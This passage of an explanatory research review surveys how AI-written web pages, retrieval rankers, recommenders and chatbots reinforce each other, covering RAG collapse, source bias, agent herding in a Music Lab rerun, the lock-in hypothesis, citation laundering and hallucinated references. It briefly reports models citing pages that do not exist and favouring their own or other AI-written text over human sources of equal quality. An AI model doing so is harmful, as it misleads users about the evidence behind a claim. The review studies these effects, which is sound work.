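| Synthetic pages added | Synthetic share of pool | Share of results, keyword ranking | Share of results, language-model ranking | Share of citations, keyword ranking | Share of citations, language-model ranking |
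|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 45% | 56% | 53% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 80% | 87% | 82% |

Shares can't rise above 100%, so odds measure the amplification more fairly. The odds here are the number of synthetic pages for each original page. With ten of each in the pool, the odds are 1. Keyword ranking gave results that were 68% synthetic, which raised the odds to about 2.1 (68/32). Language-model ranking raised them to about 3.2.

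With 20 synthetic pages, the odds in the pool were 2 and keyword ranking raised them to 4.2, again an amplification of about 2.1. The language-model ranker's amplification fell to 2.0, so it was no longer higher than keyword ranking's. The figures for five synthetic pages understate the effect because the top ten could include at most five synthetic pages. On average, it included 4.3 of them under keyword ranking and 4.5 under the language model.

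Some of this amplification is good ranking. A stronger model, which judged every page against the reference answers, found the correct answer in 67% of the synthetic pages and only 52% of the originals. The synthetic pages were also written to include the right keywords. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pages made for search engines can crowd out the pages they came from, but not that rankers favour text because AI wrote it. In a second version with deliberately misleading pages, keyword ranking let some into the top ten, while the language-model ranker excluded nearly all of them.

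### Why accuracy can stay level

Answer accuracy in the main experiment stayed between 68% and 71% under both rankers, even when four-fifths of the results were synthetic. A company that monitored only the quality of its answers would not have noticed the synthetic results. The synthetic pages repeated material from the ten originals, so the model still had the facts it needed. But eight pages that rework the same few sources are not independent, so their agreement gives a reader less reason for confidence than the number of citations suggests.

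An earlier simulation shows that a level average can also hide errors that have become permanent. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated ten rounds of searching and writing, using 200 questions from each of four question-answering collections. In each round, five language models answered every question, and the researchers added the answers to the searchable documents before the next round.

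The first batch of AI text generally improved search results. With keyword search on one set of trivia questions, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. Over the following rounds, that measure fell by about 20% on the two collections for which the paper gives figures. Human text fell below 10% of the top 50 results, although each round added five AI documents per question, which was enough to fill the list by the end.

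The models' answers were about as accurate in the last round as in the first. Chen and colleagues explain this by separating the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. By round ten, nearly all of the top documents for the first group contained the correct answer, and nearly none did for the second. Correct human-written pages still existed for many questions in the second group, but they now ranked below AI-written pages that repeated the wrong answer. Fewer than 1% of questions changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between late rounds.

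### Do ranking programs prefer AI text?

Source bias is a tendency to rank AI-written text above human text of equal relevance. Dai, Zhou and colleagues named it in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023), after an experiment designed to hold relevance constant. They had Llama 2 and ChatGPT rewrite scientific abstracts, and had Llama 2 also rewrite Wikipedia passages. They then mixed the rewrites with the originals and ran searches over both.

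Neural retrievers, which convert the question and each document into lists of numbers called embeddings and rank documents by how closely the numbers match, tended to place the AI version higher. The bias was even stronger in re-rankers, which reorder the first set of results more carefully. According to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), keyword ranking does not consistently favor either kind of text. The amplification that Yu and colleagues found under keyword ranking therefore probably came from the keywords and content of their synthetic pages.

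Dai and colleagues suggested that neural retrievers match AI text more easily because it is more focused and predictable. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) extended this idea, claiming that retrievers score predictable, low-perplexity documents too highly.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested whether predictability explains retrievers' bias toward AI-written text, using pairs of human and AI passages with the same meaning. If it does, a retriever should usually give the higher score to the passage that is more predictable to its own network. This happened about half the time, as it would by chance, and in one case only 42% of the time.

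Xion and Nejdl reproduced the original bias but traced it to training. Before it was trained on examples of relevant passages, a retriever called Contriever ranked a relevant human abstract first for 27.7% of queries about scientific claims and an AI version first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, a dataset of such examples, it ranked a human abstract first for 24.0% and an AI version first for 31.0%. Other retrievers without this training favoured human text on one collection and AI text on another.

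*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion in a larger comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 collections, and suggests that training on relevance labels can create the preference. The five retrievers trained mainly on these labels favoured AI text on every collection, though not always by a statistically significant margin. General-purpose and untrained retrievers gave mixed results.

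The likely cause is the passages that people marked as relevant. On average, these are more predictable and use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection, and AI text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever can learn to treat this style as a sign of relevance and then score AI text higher for it. Predictability is only a small part of the style, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was never stronger than −0.033. The finding therefore fits the near-chance result of Xion and Nejdl.

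Source bias is therefore avoidable. Huang and colleagues reduced it by choosing training examples in which relevant and irrelevant passages had a similar style, and separately by removing the part of each embedding that reflected style. But training on AI text could make the bias worse. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written Wikipedia passages, it put the human version first for 41.7% of questions and the AI version first for 14.6%. When they trained it on AI rewrites of those passages, it put the human version first for 22.1% and the AI version first for 36.7%. Most of the other retrievers also shifted towards AI text, so a company that trains its ranker on recent web pages without checking who wrote them may make it favour AI text.

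### When a model retrieves its own answers

Search can also narrow what a model writes. A model that retrieves documents made from its own earlier answers can begin to give nearly the same answer every time, which Druck and Smith (2026) call "RAG collapse" in *RAG Collapse*. They had a model answer a question ten times from a set of real web pages, then rewrite one or more of the answers as online articles without changing the substance. They added the articles to the original pages, or replaced the pages with them, and had the model answer again.

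They ran this loop in three designs. The results below are for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 comparison questions, such as which restaurants are best, and 57 other open questions, such as how to improve a personal brand.

| Design | What happens in each round | Comparison questions collapsed at the end | Other open questions collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All (10 rounds) | New self-authored articles replace every page | 88% | 91% |
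| Replace One (20 rounds) | One self-authored article replaces one original page | 88% | 95% |
| Search (30 rounds) | One self-authored article joins the pool, and a search picks ten passages | 77% | 75% |

A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. Any other question counted as collapsed when a model compared ten pairs of answers and judged every pair to be paraphrases. Druck and Smith left out questions with a single correct answer, because users would want identical answers to those. Their results therefore measure lost variety, not errors.

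Of 1,528 runs, 79.6% ended in collapse, while about 8% already met the definition of collapse before any self-authored article appeared. About two-thirds of the runs used the Search design, the most realistic one, and roughly 75% of those collapsed. Collapse also occurred with models from companies other than OpenAI. In the Replace One design, 92% of runs on comparison questions collapsed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80% with Gemini 3 Pro. In control runs without self-authored articles, the answers did not collapse.

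Replacing a single article caused much of the collapse. After one round of Replace One, when one of the five to ten pages was self-authored, the share of comparison questions that had collapsed rose from 3% to 23%. Replacing every page raised it to only 29%. Among the other open questions, replacing one article raised the share from 21% to 51%.

Which answer survives depends partly on luck. When the researchers asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, one streamer who appeared in half of the first answers was in every answer by the fifth round, while another who had appeared often was gone. Nine runs of the same question ended with different lists. By the earlier test for direction, this looks more like the random drift of the re-weighted die than a steady pull towards one answer. Items that appeared in most of the first answers were more likely to survive, but even those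 that appeared in all ten dropped out 7% to 10% of the time.

The way the models summarise pages may add to the narrowing. An item that only a few of the ten pages mentioned tended to appear in a larger share of the answers than of the pages, and the effect levelled off once about five pages mentioned it. An item in half the pages could therefore appear in nearly every answer, and then in nearly every new article. Questions whose first answers were longer and named more things were somewhat more resistant to collapse.

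### Self-preference or better pages?

Druck and Smith attribute the influence of a single article to self-preference, a model's tendency to cite its own text more than other text of equal quality. In the second round of Replace One, the self-authored articles had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as AI-written and 7.4% for human-written ones. AI authorship alone therefore made little difference.

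To test whether the self-authored articles were cited more because they were better, the researchers had GPT-5.2 score every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-authored articles scored higher on most of them, especially on how directly they answered the question. But among pages with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rate was 38.2% for the 75 self-authored articles and 13.3% for the 118 originals. A regression that adjusted for all eight scores estimated the advantage of self-authorship at 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 23 to 29.

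This is good evidence that the scores don't account for the whole gap, but it doesn't establish that the model prefers its own writing. The model had written each article to answer the exact question, drawing on the other pages in the set. No ordinary web page has that advantage, and a score for directness or thoroughness may capture only part of it. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of content and style. They suggest testing whether a model also over-cites another model's articles. If it does, "self-preference" is the wrong name, and the loop would be more worrying because any model's pages could start it.

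Labelling sources by author can have the opposite effect. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* told three models who had written each source and found that the models can favour sources labelled as human-written. Druck and Smith gave no such labels, and web pages rarely carry them.

### Different models, one database

Narrowing doesn't require a biased ranker or a model that reads only its own work. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared database of 20 posts about cryptocurrency. Seven were positive, seven neutral and six negative. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the database and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin, and the researchers added these sentences to the database. The original posts were never removed, but by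 the end they made up only a tenth of the database.

The researchers converted the sentences to embeddings and measured the distance between the models' average answers, which fell from about 20 to about 5. Each model's own answers also became more alike. In the first round, one model predicted a stable price of around $30,000 and another named PayPal, JPMorgan and Tesla as companies adopting cryptocurrency. By the last round, all three models wrote almost the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutions, regulation, volatility and security. The price and the company names had disappeared, much as details did from the news article in Ghafouri and Ferrara's rewriting chains.

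A simplified mathematical version shows why sharing alone can cause this. Suppose each model is a set of weights on a few fixed opinions and reads k posts in a round. Each post moves the model's weights a fraction 1/k of the way towards the average of everything posted so far. That average is the same for every model, so on average the difference between any two models shrinks:

difference after a round ≈ difference before × (1 − 1/k)^k

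For a large k, the factor is about 0.37, so less than 1% of the original difference remains after five rounds. Real language models converge more slowly and may never match completely, because each model's training still affects what it writes.

Wang and colleagues regard the convergence as neither good nor bad in itself. Three models that had read the same strong evidence ought to agree, but no new evidence about Bitcoin arrived in any of the 60 rounds. The experiment took about eight hours and covered one question, and the short answers made convergence easier.

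### How much AI text do chatbots cite?

Chatbots already cite a lot of AI text. Druck and Smith collected the references ChatGPT gave for their own questions and estimated that 38.9% were AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, counting pages that the detector GPTZero labelled either AI or mixed. Both figures are far above the 7.3% that Allaham and Diakopoulos found for ChatGPT.

The subject of the questions explains part of the gap. In January, Druck and Smith's figure was 41.1% for comparison questions, which marketers work hard to influence, but 20.6% for other open questions. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked about politics, health and the environment. Their 7.3% is a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text they could not extract. If they could extract text from the same proportion of pages for ChatGPT as for the other services, the share among pages they could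 check was about 10%. They also used a different detector and left out pages that it rated only "possibly AI". Both audits covered pages that exist, but chatbots also cite some that don't.

Most of the AI-written pages in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit came from obscure sites. The 25 sites that the chatbots cited most, led by Wikipedia, received 24% of all citations but supplied only 3% of the AI-written pages. One of the larger suppliers was Factually, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool". The chatbots cited 28 of its AI-written pages, a simple example of the loop in which one AI service cites what another has generated.

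Neither audit clearly shows the amplification that Yu and colleagues measured. In their simulation, search doubled the odds that a page was AI-written. Applied to Visokay and colleagues' figure of 32.8% for English-only pages, that doubling would make about half of the cited pages AI-written, but both audits found less. The comparison is rough because the detectors, dates and subjects differ. The audits may have found less partly because commercial search engines also use links and other signs of a site's standing, which the simulation left out. These signs favour central sites, where AI text is rarer, but ranking by them also creates feedback that makes popular sites more popular.

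RAG collapse is even harder to find on the real web. Pages that came from ChatGPT's own answers caused collapse in Druck and Smith's simulations, but the researchers could not tell which of ChatGPT's real references were pages of this kind. They also work at Graphite, a marketing firm with an interest in showing that a few well-placed articles can change chatbots' answers. They have published their raw data, so others can check the results.

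The biggest difference between the simulations and the web is that no humans publish new pages in the simulations. Druck and Smith left these pages out because they would have had to guess their number and quality. A steady supply of new human pages would probably slow the collapse, as direct observation slowed the drift in the iterated-learning example, but only if the search selects them. In the Search design, self-authored articles took more than their proportional share of the ten retrieved passages, although the original pages always stayed in the pool.

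## What do popularity rankings and recommendations add?

Ranking items by popularity lets small early leads grow, because the page with the most clicks, votes or links gets the best position, which brings it more of them. Early luck can decide which of several equally good items most readers see. If readers share a preference, the counts also pass it on to later readers. Experiments with people and AI agents show large effects on what readers choose, but the evidence that recommendations change what they believe is much weaker.

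### How the loop works

A recommender system predicts what a user will choose and shows its top predictions. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that the user's responses become new training data, so small distortions compound. The loop can distort the data, the popularity counts and the readers themselves.

Exposure bias distorts the data, because the system gets responses only to items it has shown. Suppose two articles are equally good, and 10% of the people who see either one click on it. If the system shows the first article 1,000 times and the second 100 times, it records 100 clicks on the first and 10 on the second. A ranking by total clicks would put the first article far ahead. Dividing clicks by showings would correct this, but an article that nobody has seen has no click rate.

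Popularity also reinforces itself when readers take a high count as a sign of quality. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes how this conformity grows as more lopsided counts lead more readers to follow the majority. Correcting for exposure does not remove this effect, because readers do choose the popular item more often.

Finally, recommendations may change the reader. Someone who sees ten articles about a subject may become more interested in it, so the system's next prediction is right partly because of what it recommended earlier. A more varied list would not immediately reverse the change in interest.

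### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is a mathematical model of how popularity reinforces itself. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The balls could stand for clicks on two equally good articles.

The chance of drawing red twice in a row is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Likewise, after ten draws, every number of reds from none to ten is equally likely. Red's share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

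The early draws matter most because each new ball is a smaller part of the total than the one before. When the urn holds 9 red balls and 3 blue ones, red's final share averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. When it holds 75 red and 25 blue, the average is the same but the standard deviation is only about 4 points.

The outcome also depends on how strongly the counts affect the next draw:

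| Chance of drawing a colour is proportional to | Chance of red when it leads 2 to 1 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of its count | 59% | Both colours approach 50% |
| Its count | 67% | Red settles at a random share |
| The square of its count | 80% | One colour eventually wins every draw |
| Its count, with each red ball weighted 1.5 times | 75% | Red approaches 100% |

Chance determines which color wins in the third row, but in the last row a small, constant preference for red determines the winner and makes the urn drift toward red.

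Readers who ignore the counts can correct an early accident, but slowly. If a fixed share of readers choose red with a probability that reflects its real appeal, and the rest choose in proportion to the counts, red's share always approaches its real appeal. When half the readers choose independently, the expected gap halves each time the total number of choices quadruples. When only 10% do, the total has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. If readers who follow the counts choose in proportion to their squares instead, an early lead can be permanent. For example, if a fifth of readers choose at random between two equally good articles and the rest follow the squared counts, one article ends up with about 89% of the choices.

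### Eight histories of the same songs

Nobody can rerun history on a real website to see whether a different item would have become the most popular. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this by dividing participants among separate versions of an online music market, now known as Music Lab. The 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

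The researchers ran this twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a random grid. The second time, participants who saw download counts got a list ordered by downloads instead. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among participants who chose independently, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The inequality and the differences between worlds were both greater with the ordered list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish at almost any rank.

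In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reversed the displayed popularity of the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the most appealing songs eventually regained their popularity.

The original market also partly corrected itself. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent choices. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later half matched the independent ranking more closely. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the random grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the ordered list. This is consistent with an urn model in which enough people rely on their own taste.

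### Simulated recommenders

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), an early simulation study, gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes to separate the effect of narrower exposure from that of changing tastes. Ten new items were added at each step. When the recommender trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, but the effect faded. When it retrained at every step on choices it had already influenced, users' choices stayed more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, and users got no extra benefit from the items. The users whom the system served worst tended to become the most like their nearest neighbours.

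*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) instead models a user whose interest in an item changes each time it is shown. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, interest in an item that keeps reappearing moves towards an extreme. This happened quickly with a recommender that had perfect information about the user's interests, and slowly with random recommendations. A steady supply of new items could prevent it by letting the system limit how often it showed each one. But the model leaves out boredom with repeated items, so it shows only that a user's tastes could change this way, not that they usually do.

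Recommendations can make each person's reading more varied while making the whole population's less varied. Suppose three people each read about a different subject, and a recommender then leads all of them to read about the same two. Each person now reads about two subjects instead of one, but the group covers two instead of three. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in simulations based on Amazon shopping data. Demand in the simulations also concentrated on a few popular products. An audit of individual users' feeds could therefore miss a loss of variety in the shared information.

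### Language models as recommenders

Replacing an older recommender with a language model does not necessarily make the narrowing worse. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two traditional systems with two "generative" ones. The generative systems represent each product as a short series of codes, which they generate much as a language model generates text. Language models played between 5,000 and 20,000 simulated users, who chose products over 15 rounds, and the recommenders were retrained after each round. The generative systems generally kept users' recommendations broader and less alike. However, the codes they generated still became more concentrated, especially when the codes reflected who had bought a product rather than its description. Larger models kept more niche products in circulation.

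Park, Lee and Lee (2026) reached a less favourable result in *EchoTrace*. Language models that wrote user profiles, added training data or ranked products could amplify popularity bias, and the products shown to different groups became more polarised over time. By default, their simulation treated every recommended item as one the user had consumed, which removes the user's own choices, the main thing that could slow the feedback loop.

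A language model can also learn what is popular from its training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often people, places and other named things appeared in the public training data of OLMo, an open model family. Models' judgements of popularity followed these counts more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia. If AI systems write more about things they already treat as popular, a later model trained on that text may overrate their popularity, even without a recommender.

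### When agents see the counts

Hashemi and colleagues also reran Music Lab with AI agents. They generated 48 new songs and gave agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent chose four titles, read those lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose independently. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw the counts, half with the titles in random order and half with the titles ordered by popularity.

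The researchers measured how far each group's recommendations departed from the independent ones. With titles in random order, the average departure was about nine times as large as in the human experiment, and with ordered titles it was about four times as large. The agents did not reliably correct themselves. With ordered titles, the later recommendations were on average no closer to the independent ranking than the earlier ones.

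More capable models followed the crowd less. With ordered titles, GPT-5 followed it about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, departed more than eight times as far as people did. Herding may therefore weaken as models improve, though the less susceptible models did not reliably correct themselves either.

The comparison with people is rough, because people heard the songs and chose how many to try. An agent that must pick four of 48 titles also has little information besides the counts, so following them may be sensible. Letting agents pick 12 titles reduced the herding but did not remove it. Each group was also made up of copies of one model, whose votes contain less independent information than the same number of votes from different people.

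Popularity rankings may change agents' wording more consistently than their opinions. In Usman and Williamson (2026), *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, groups of 12 agents wrote short posts about platform policy for six rounds and voted on each other's posts. Agents that saw the most-liked posts ended up with slightly more similar wording than agents that saw only the topic. The difference was about 0.01 on a scale where 1 means the same mix of words.

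The effect on opinions was less clear. Among four small models, the feed reduced the share of agents that kept an initial minority view by 3.9 percentage points, but most of that came from one model. Three larger models showed no clear effect. The experiment also had no group that saw posts in random order, so even the change in wording may come from reading other agents' posts rather than from the ranking.

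Agents that shop for people respond to popularity too. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that they favoured products with more and higher ratings, and that a product's position on the page also mattered. After Google updated one Gemini model, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. If many people use the same model, one update could change which products gain an early lead on many sites at once.

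### Do models prefer items that models describe?

A shared preference for AI-written descriptions would push these loops in a consistent direction. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested for this preference in *AI–AI bias*, using 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. For each item, a language model chose between a human-written description and an AI-written one. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each text.

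| Item and writer of the AI description | People who chose the AI description | Models that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap was largest for products. If the GPT-4 rates held generally, AI-written product descriptions would win most comparisons once models made just over a quarter of the choices. But only 13 people judged the items, six for each type, so the human figures are uncertain. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

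Researchers disagree about whether models' preference for AI-written descriptions is bias or good judgement. In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the AI descriptions might be better written, or that models might respond to a style and not to AI authorship. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that they count as bias only the amount by which models' preference exceeds people's. They accepted that style could be the cause, but argued that describing a product in that style doesn't make the product better. For drift, the cause of the preference matters less than whether models share it.

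Models appear to share a preference for model-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data to see whether models favoured their own writing over other models' writing. The estimated advantage for their own writing was only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), and all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. This suggests that a page written by one model could also gain an advantage with others, a question Druck and Smith left open about RAG collapse.

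In the typical test for which Żatuchin had position data, the model chose by position instead of content in about 40% of pairs, picking the first text in both orders or the second text in both. Such choices can hide a strong preference. A model that chooses by position in 40% of pairs and picks the AI text in 90% of the rest would pick it only 74% of the time overall.

### The lock-in hypothesis

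People and AI models can also reinforce each other's beliefs. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users and then learn them again from those users, until the population settles on a false belief that is hard to change.

In one mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown number. Everyone keeps making new, imperfect measurements. The AI combines people's current estimates with its own, and people then combine its answer with theirs. Each person mistakenly treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that person told the AI.

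The strength of the loop depends on trust. A trust level of 0.1 means giving someone else's evidence a tenth of the weight it claims. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI, evidence that goes from people to the AI and back has its weight multiplied by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of a repeated observation by less than 1, the repeated evidence fades and everyone eventually finds the true number. At 0.9, for example, 50 trips shrink the weight to about 0.5% of its original value. If the multiplier is above 1, the repeated evidence grows faster than new evidence arrives, so early errors become permanent and early luck decides the outcome, as in the Pólya urn. At 1.1, 50 trips multiply the weight by about 117.

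With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. The formula assumes trust stays the same as the group grows, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each person in a large group less weight. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and any correction for repeated evidence, both of which would weaken the loop.

In a simulation, 100 agents repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" about four contested topics. The authority learned only from the agents' views. After 200 rounds, the agents had converged near one end of the opinion scale on every topic. GPT-4.1 nano played both the agents and the authority, so the model's biases may explain some of the convergence. The simulation also introduced no new evidence that could have changed the result.

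### What the usage data show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a free website. It contained 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart they were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

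Overall, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The stronger result was that the trend in variety turned downwards after each of the three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who used the site, should not cause a sudden turn on those dates.

This is some evidence that the switches affected users' messages, but it does not show that a feedback loop caused the change. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human text. For example, it might answer more fully and prompt fewer follow-up questions. There were only three switches, and an analysis that followed the most active users found a statistically significant fall on only two of six measures. The data also record what people typed, not what they believed. Qiu and colleagues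 call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why variety fell. They suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots.

### Does the evidence about people apply to agents?

Studies of real recommenders are less alarming than the simulations. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that people's own choices did more than the ranking algorithm to create echo chambers. They also cite three studies of online news that found evidence against such effects. Qiu and colleagues list randomised trials that found echo-chamber effects, but also contrary results, including research on what YouTube recommends to real users. Reviews of the field have not reached a firm conclusion. A recommender that narrows what people see does not necessarily change their beliefs by a similar amount.

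Some of the reasons for this may not apply to agents. People come to a website with settled tastes and also get information elsewhere. In Music Lab, their independent judgement gradually corrected the rankings. An agent that must answer from the top few results may see nothing else on the subject. The agents in the Music Lab rerun corrected themselves much less reliably.

Agents are less vulnerable than people in one respect, because a feed's effect on an agent normally ends with the task. But the agent can still change the shared information. If it chooses the most popular source, cites it and publishes the answer, the next reader finds that source with one more citation.

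## How does an unsupported claim come to look well sourced?

In citation laundering, a claim with little or no support comes to look authoritative because writers repeat it and cite one another. Each reference looks like separate support, even if all of them lead back to one guess. People did this long before chatbots existed, but AI systems can now invent references as well as repeat them. Audits show that many invented references reach published papers, but there is much less evidence that later AI systems reuse them.

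### From a guess to a reference

Suppose someone with no source writes on a forum, "I think the dam cost twice its budget." The table shows what happens to the statement in four more texts.

| Text | Wording | Source it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | "I think the dam cost twice its budget" | None |
| AI-written page about dams | "The dam reportedly cost twice its budget" | None |
| News article | "The dam reportedly cost twice its budget" | The page about dams |
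| Published AI summary of the article | "The dam cost twice its budget" | The news article |
| Online encyclopedia | "The dam cost twice its budget" | The summary |

A reader who checks the encyclopedia's reference will find a page that agrees with it. If the reader keeps tracing the claim, the news article leads to a page that cites no source and doesn't mention the forum post. Nobody had to lie for this to happen. The summary removed the doubt by dropping one word, and the encyclopedia then made the claim look reliable.

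Some of these steps are common. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's rewriting chains, a single rewrite removed half of the hedges. Law found that AI products cite Grokipedia, although Law's count does not show how many of the cited statements lacked support.

### Older forms of the problem

Loops like this, in which a source ends up supporting itself, are called circular reporting, and Wikipedia has produced them without AI. In 2008 an American student jokingly added to its article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that the animal was also called a "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers and a university press book repeated the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited one of the newspapers as its source, as *The New Yorker* reported in 2014.

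Scientists also copy references. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury examined about 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper and found misprints in 196 of them. There were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times. Misprints made independently would mostly have differed, so probably about 45 authors made their own mistakes and the rest copied someone else's. From ratios like 45 to 196, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of citing authors had read the original. This estimate may be too low, because an author can read a paper and still copy the reference from elsewhere.

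Convenience remains a common cause of errors. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, surveyed 94 researchers, and 41.5% admitted to pasting references without checking them. Most relied on the "Cite" button in Google Scholar, a search engine for research. A button like this can spread an error to people who have never read each other's work. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper called AugMix in 16 conference papers. The likely source was the cite button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews. They also found that later papers had copied a different error from one leading conference paper.

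Copied references can do more harm when they favour one side. In a 2009 *BMJ* analysis, Greenberg traced the claim that beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, damages muscle in people with inclusion body myositis. The analysis covered 242 papers on the claim, linked by 675 citations. Of ten early papers with relevant data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations. Papers with no data of their own then repeated the claim, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were a finding.

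Greenberg followed citations from paper to paper and counted 220,553 paths that supported the belief. Paths multiply quickly. If 20 papers cite a review that cites four studies, those 24 citations form 80 paths to the same four studies.

### Why copies should count for less

The strength of a source as evidence depends on how much likelier it is to make a claim when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a source is 1.5 times as likely to make it if it is true. After reading that source, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour, or 60%. Five independent sources of the same strength would give:

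odds = (3/2)^5 = 243/32, or about 7.6 to 1

That is a confidence of about 88%. But if the other four sources copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so they add no information and confidence should stay at 60%.

A copy adds some support to a claim if the copier might have caught a mistake. In the last column of the table, each copier independently catches a false claim 10% of the time and never rejects a true one.

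| Pages making the claim | All independent | All copy the first without checking | Each copier catches 10% of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% | 63% |
| 5 | 88% | 60% | 70% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% | 79% |

A reader who sees five pages usually cannot tell which column applies, and neither can an AI system that searches the web and finds five results that agree. In the retrieval experiments, for example, most results reworked the same few pages. If the copiers all check against the same database, the last column also overstates the support for the claim, because they would all miss an error in that database.

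### An audit of 111 million references

Checking whether a cited work exists is much easier than checking whether a statement is true, so invented references are the best-measured part of this problem. Researchers usually call them hallucinated references when a language model produced them. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before or without journal review, and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

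The researchers first searched for each title in two databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that were unlikely to be academic works, cleaned up the remaining titles and searched again. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

Some references to real works still failed to match, because databases have gaps and software misreads titles. The failure rate was roughly stable until late 2022, so the researchers used that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. For example, if 0.5% of references had gone unmatched before 2023 and 0.9% did in a later month, the estimate for that month would be 0.4%. This method gives a total for the collection but doesn't show which references a model invented.

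| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
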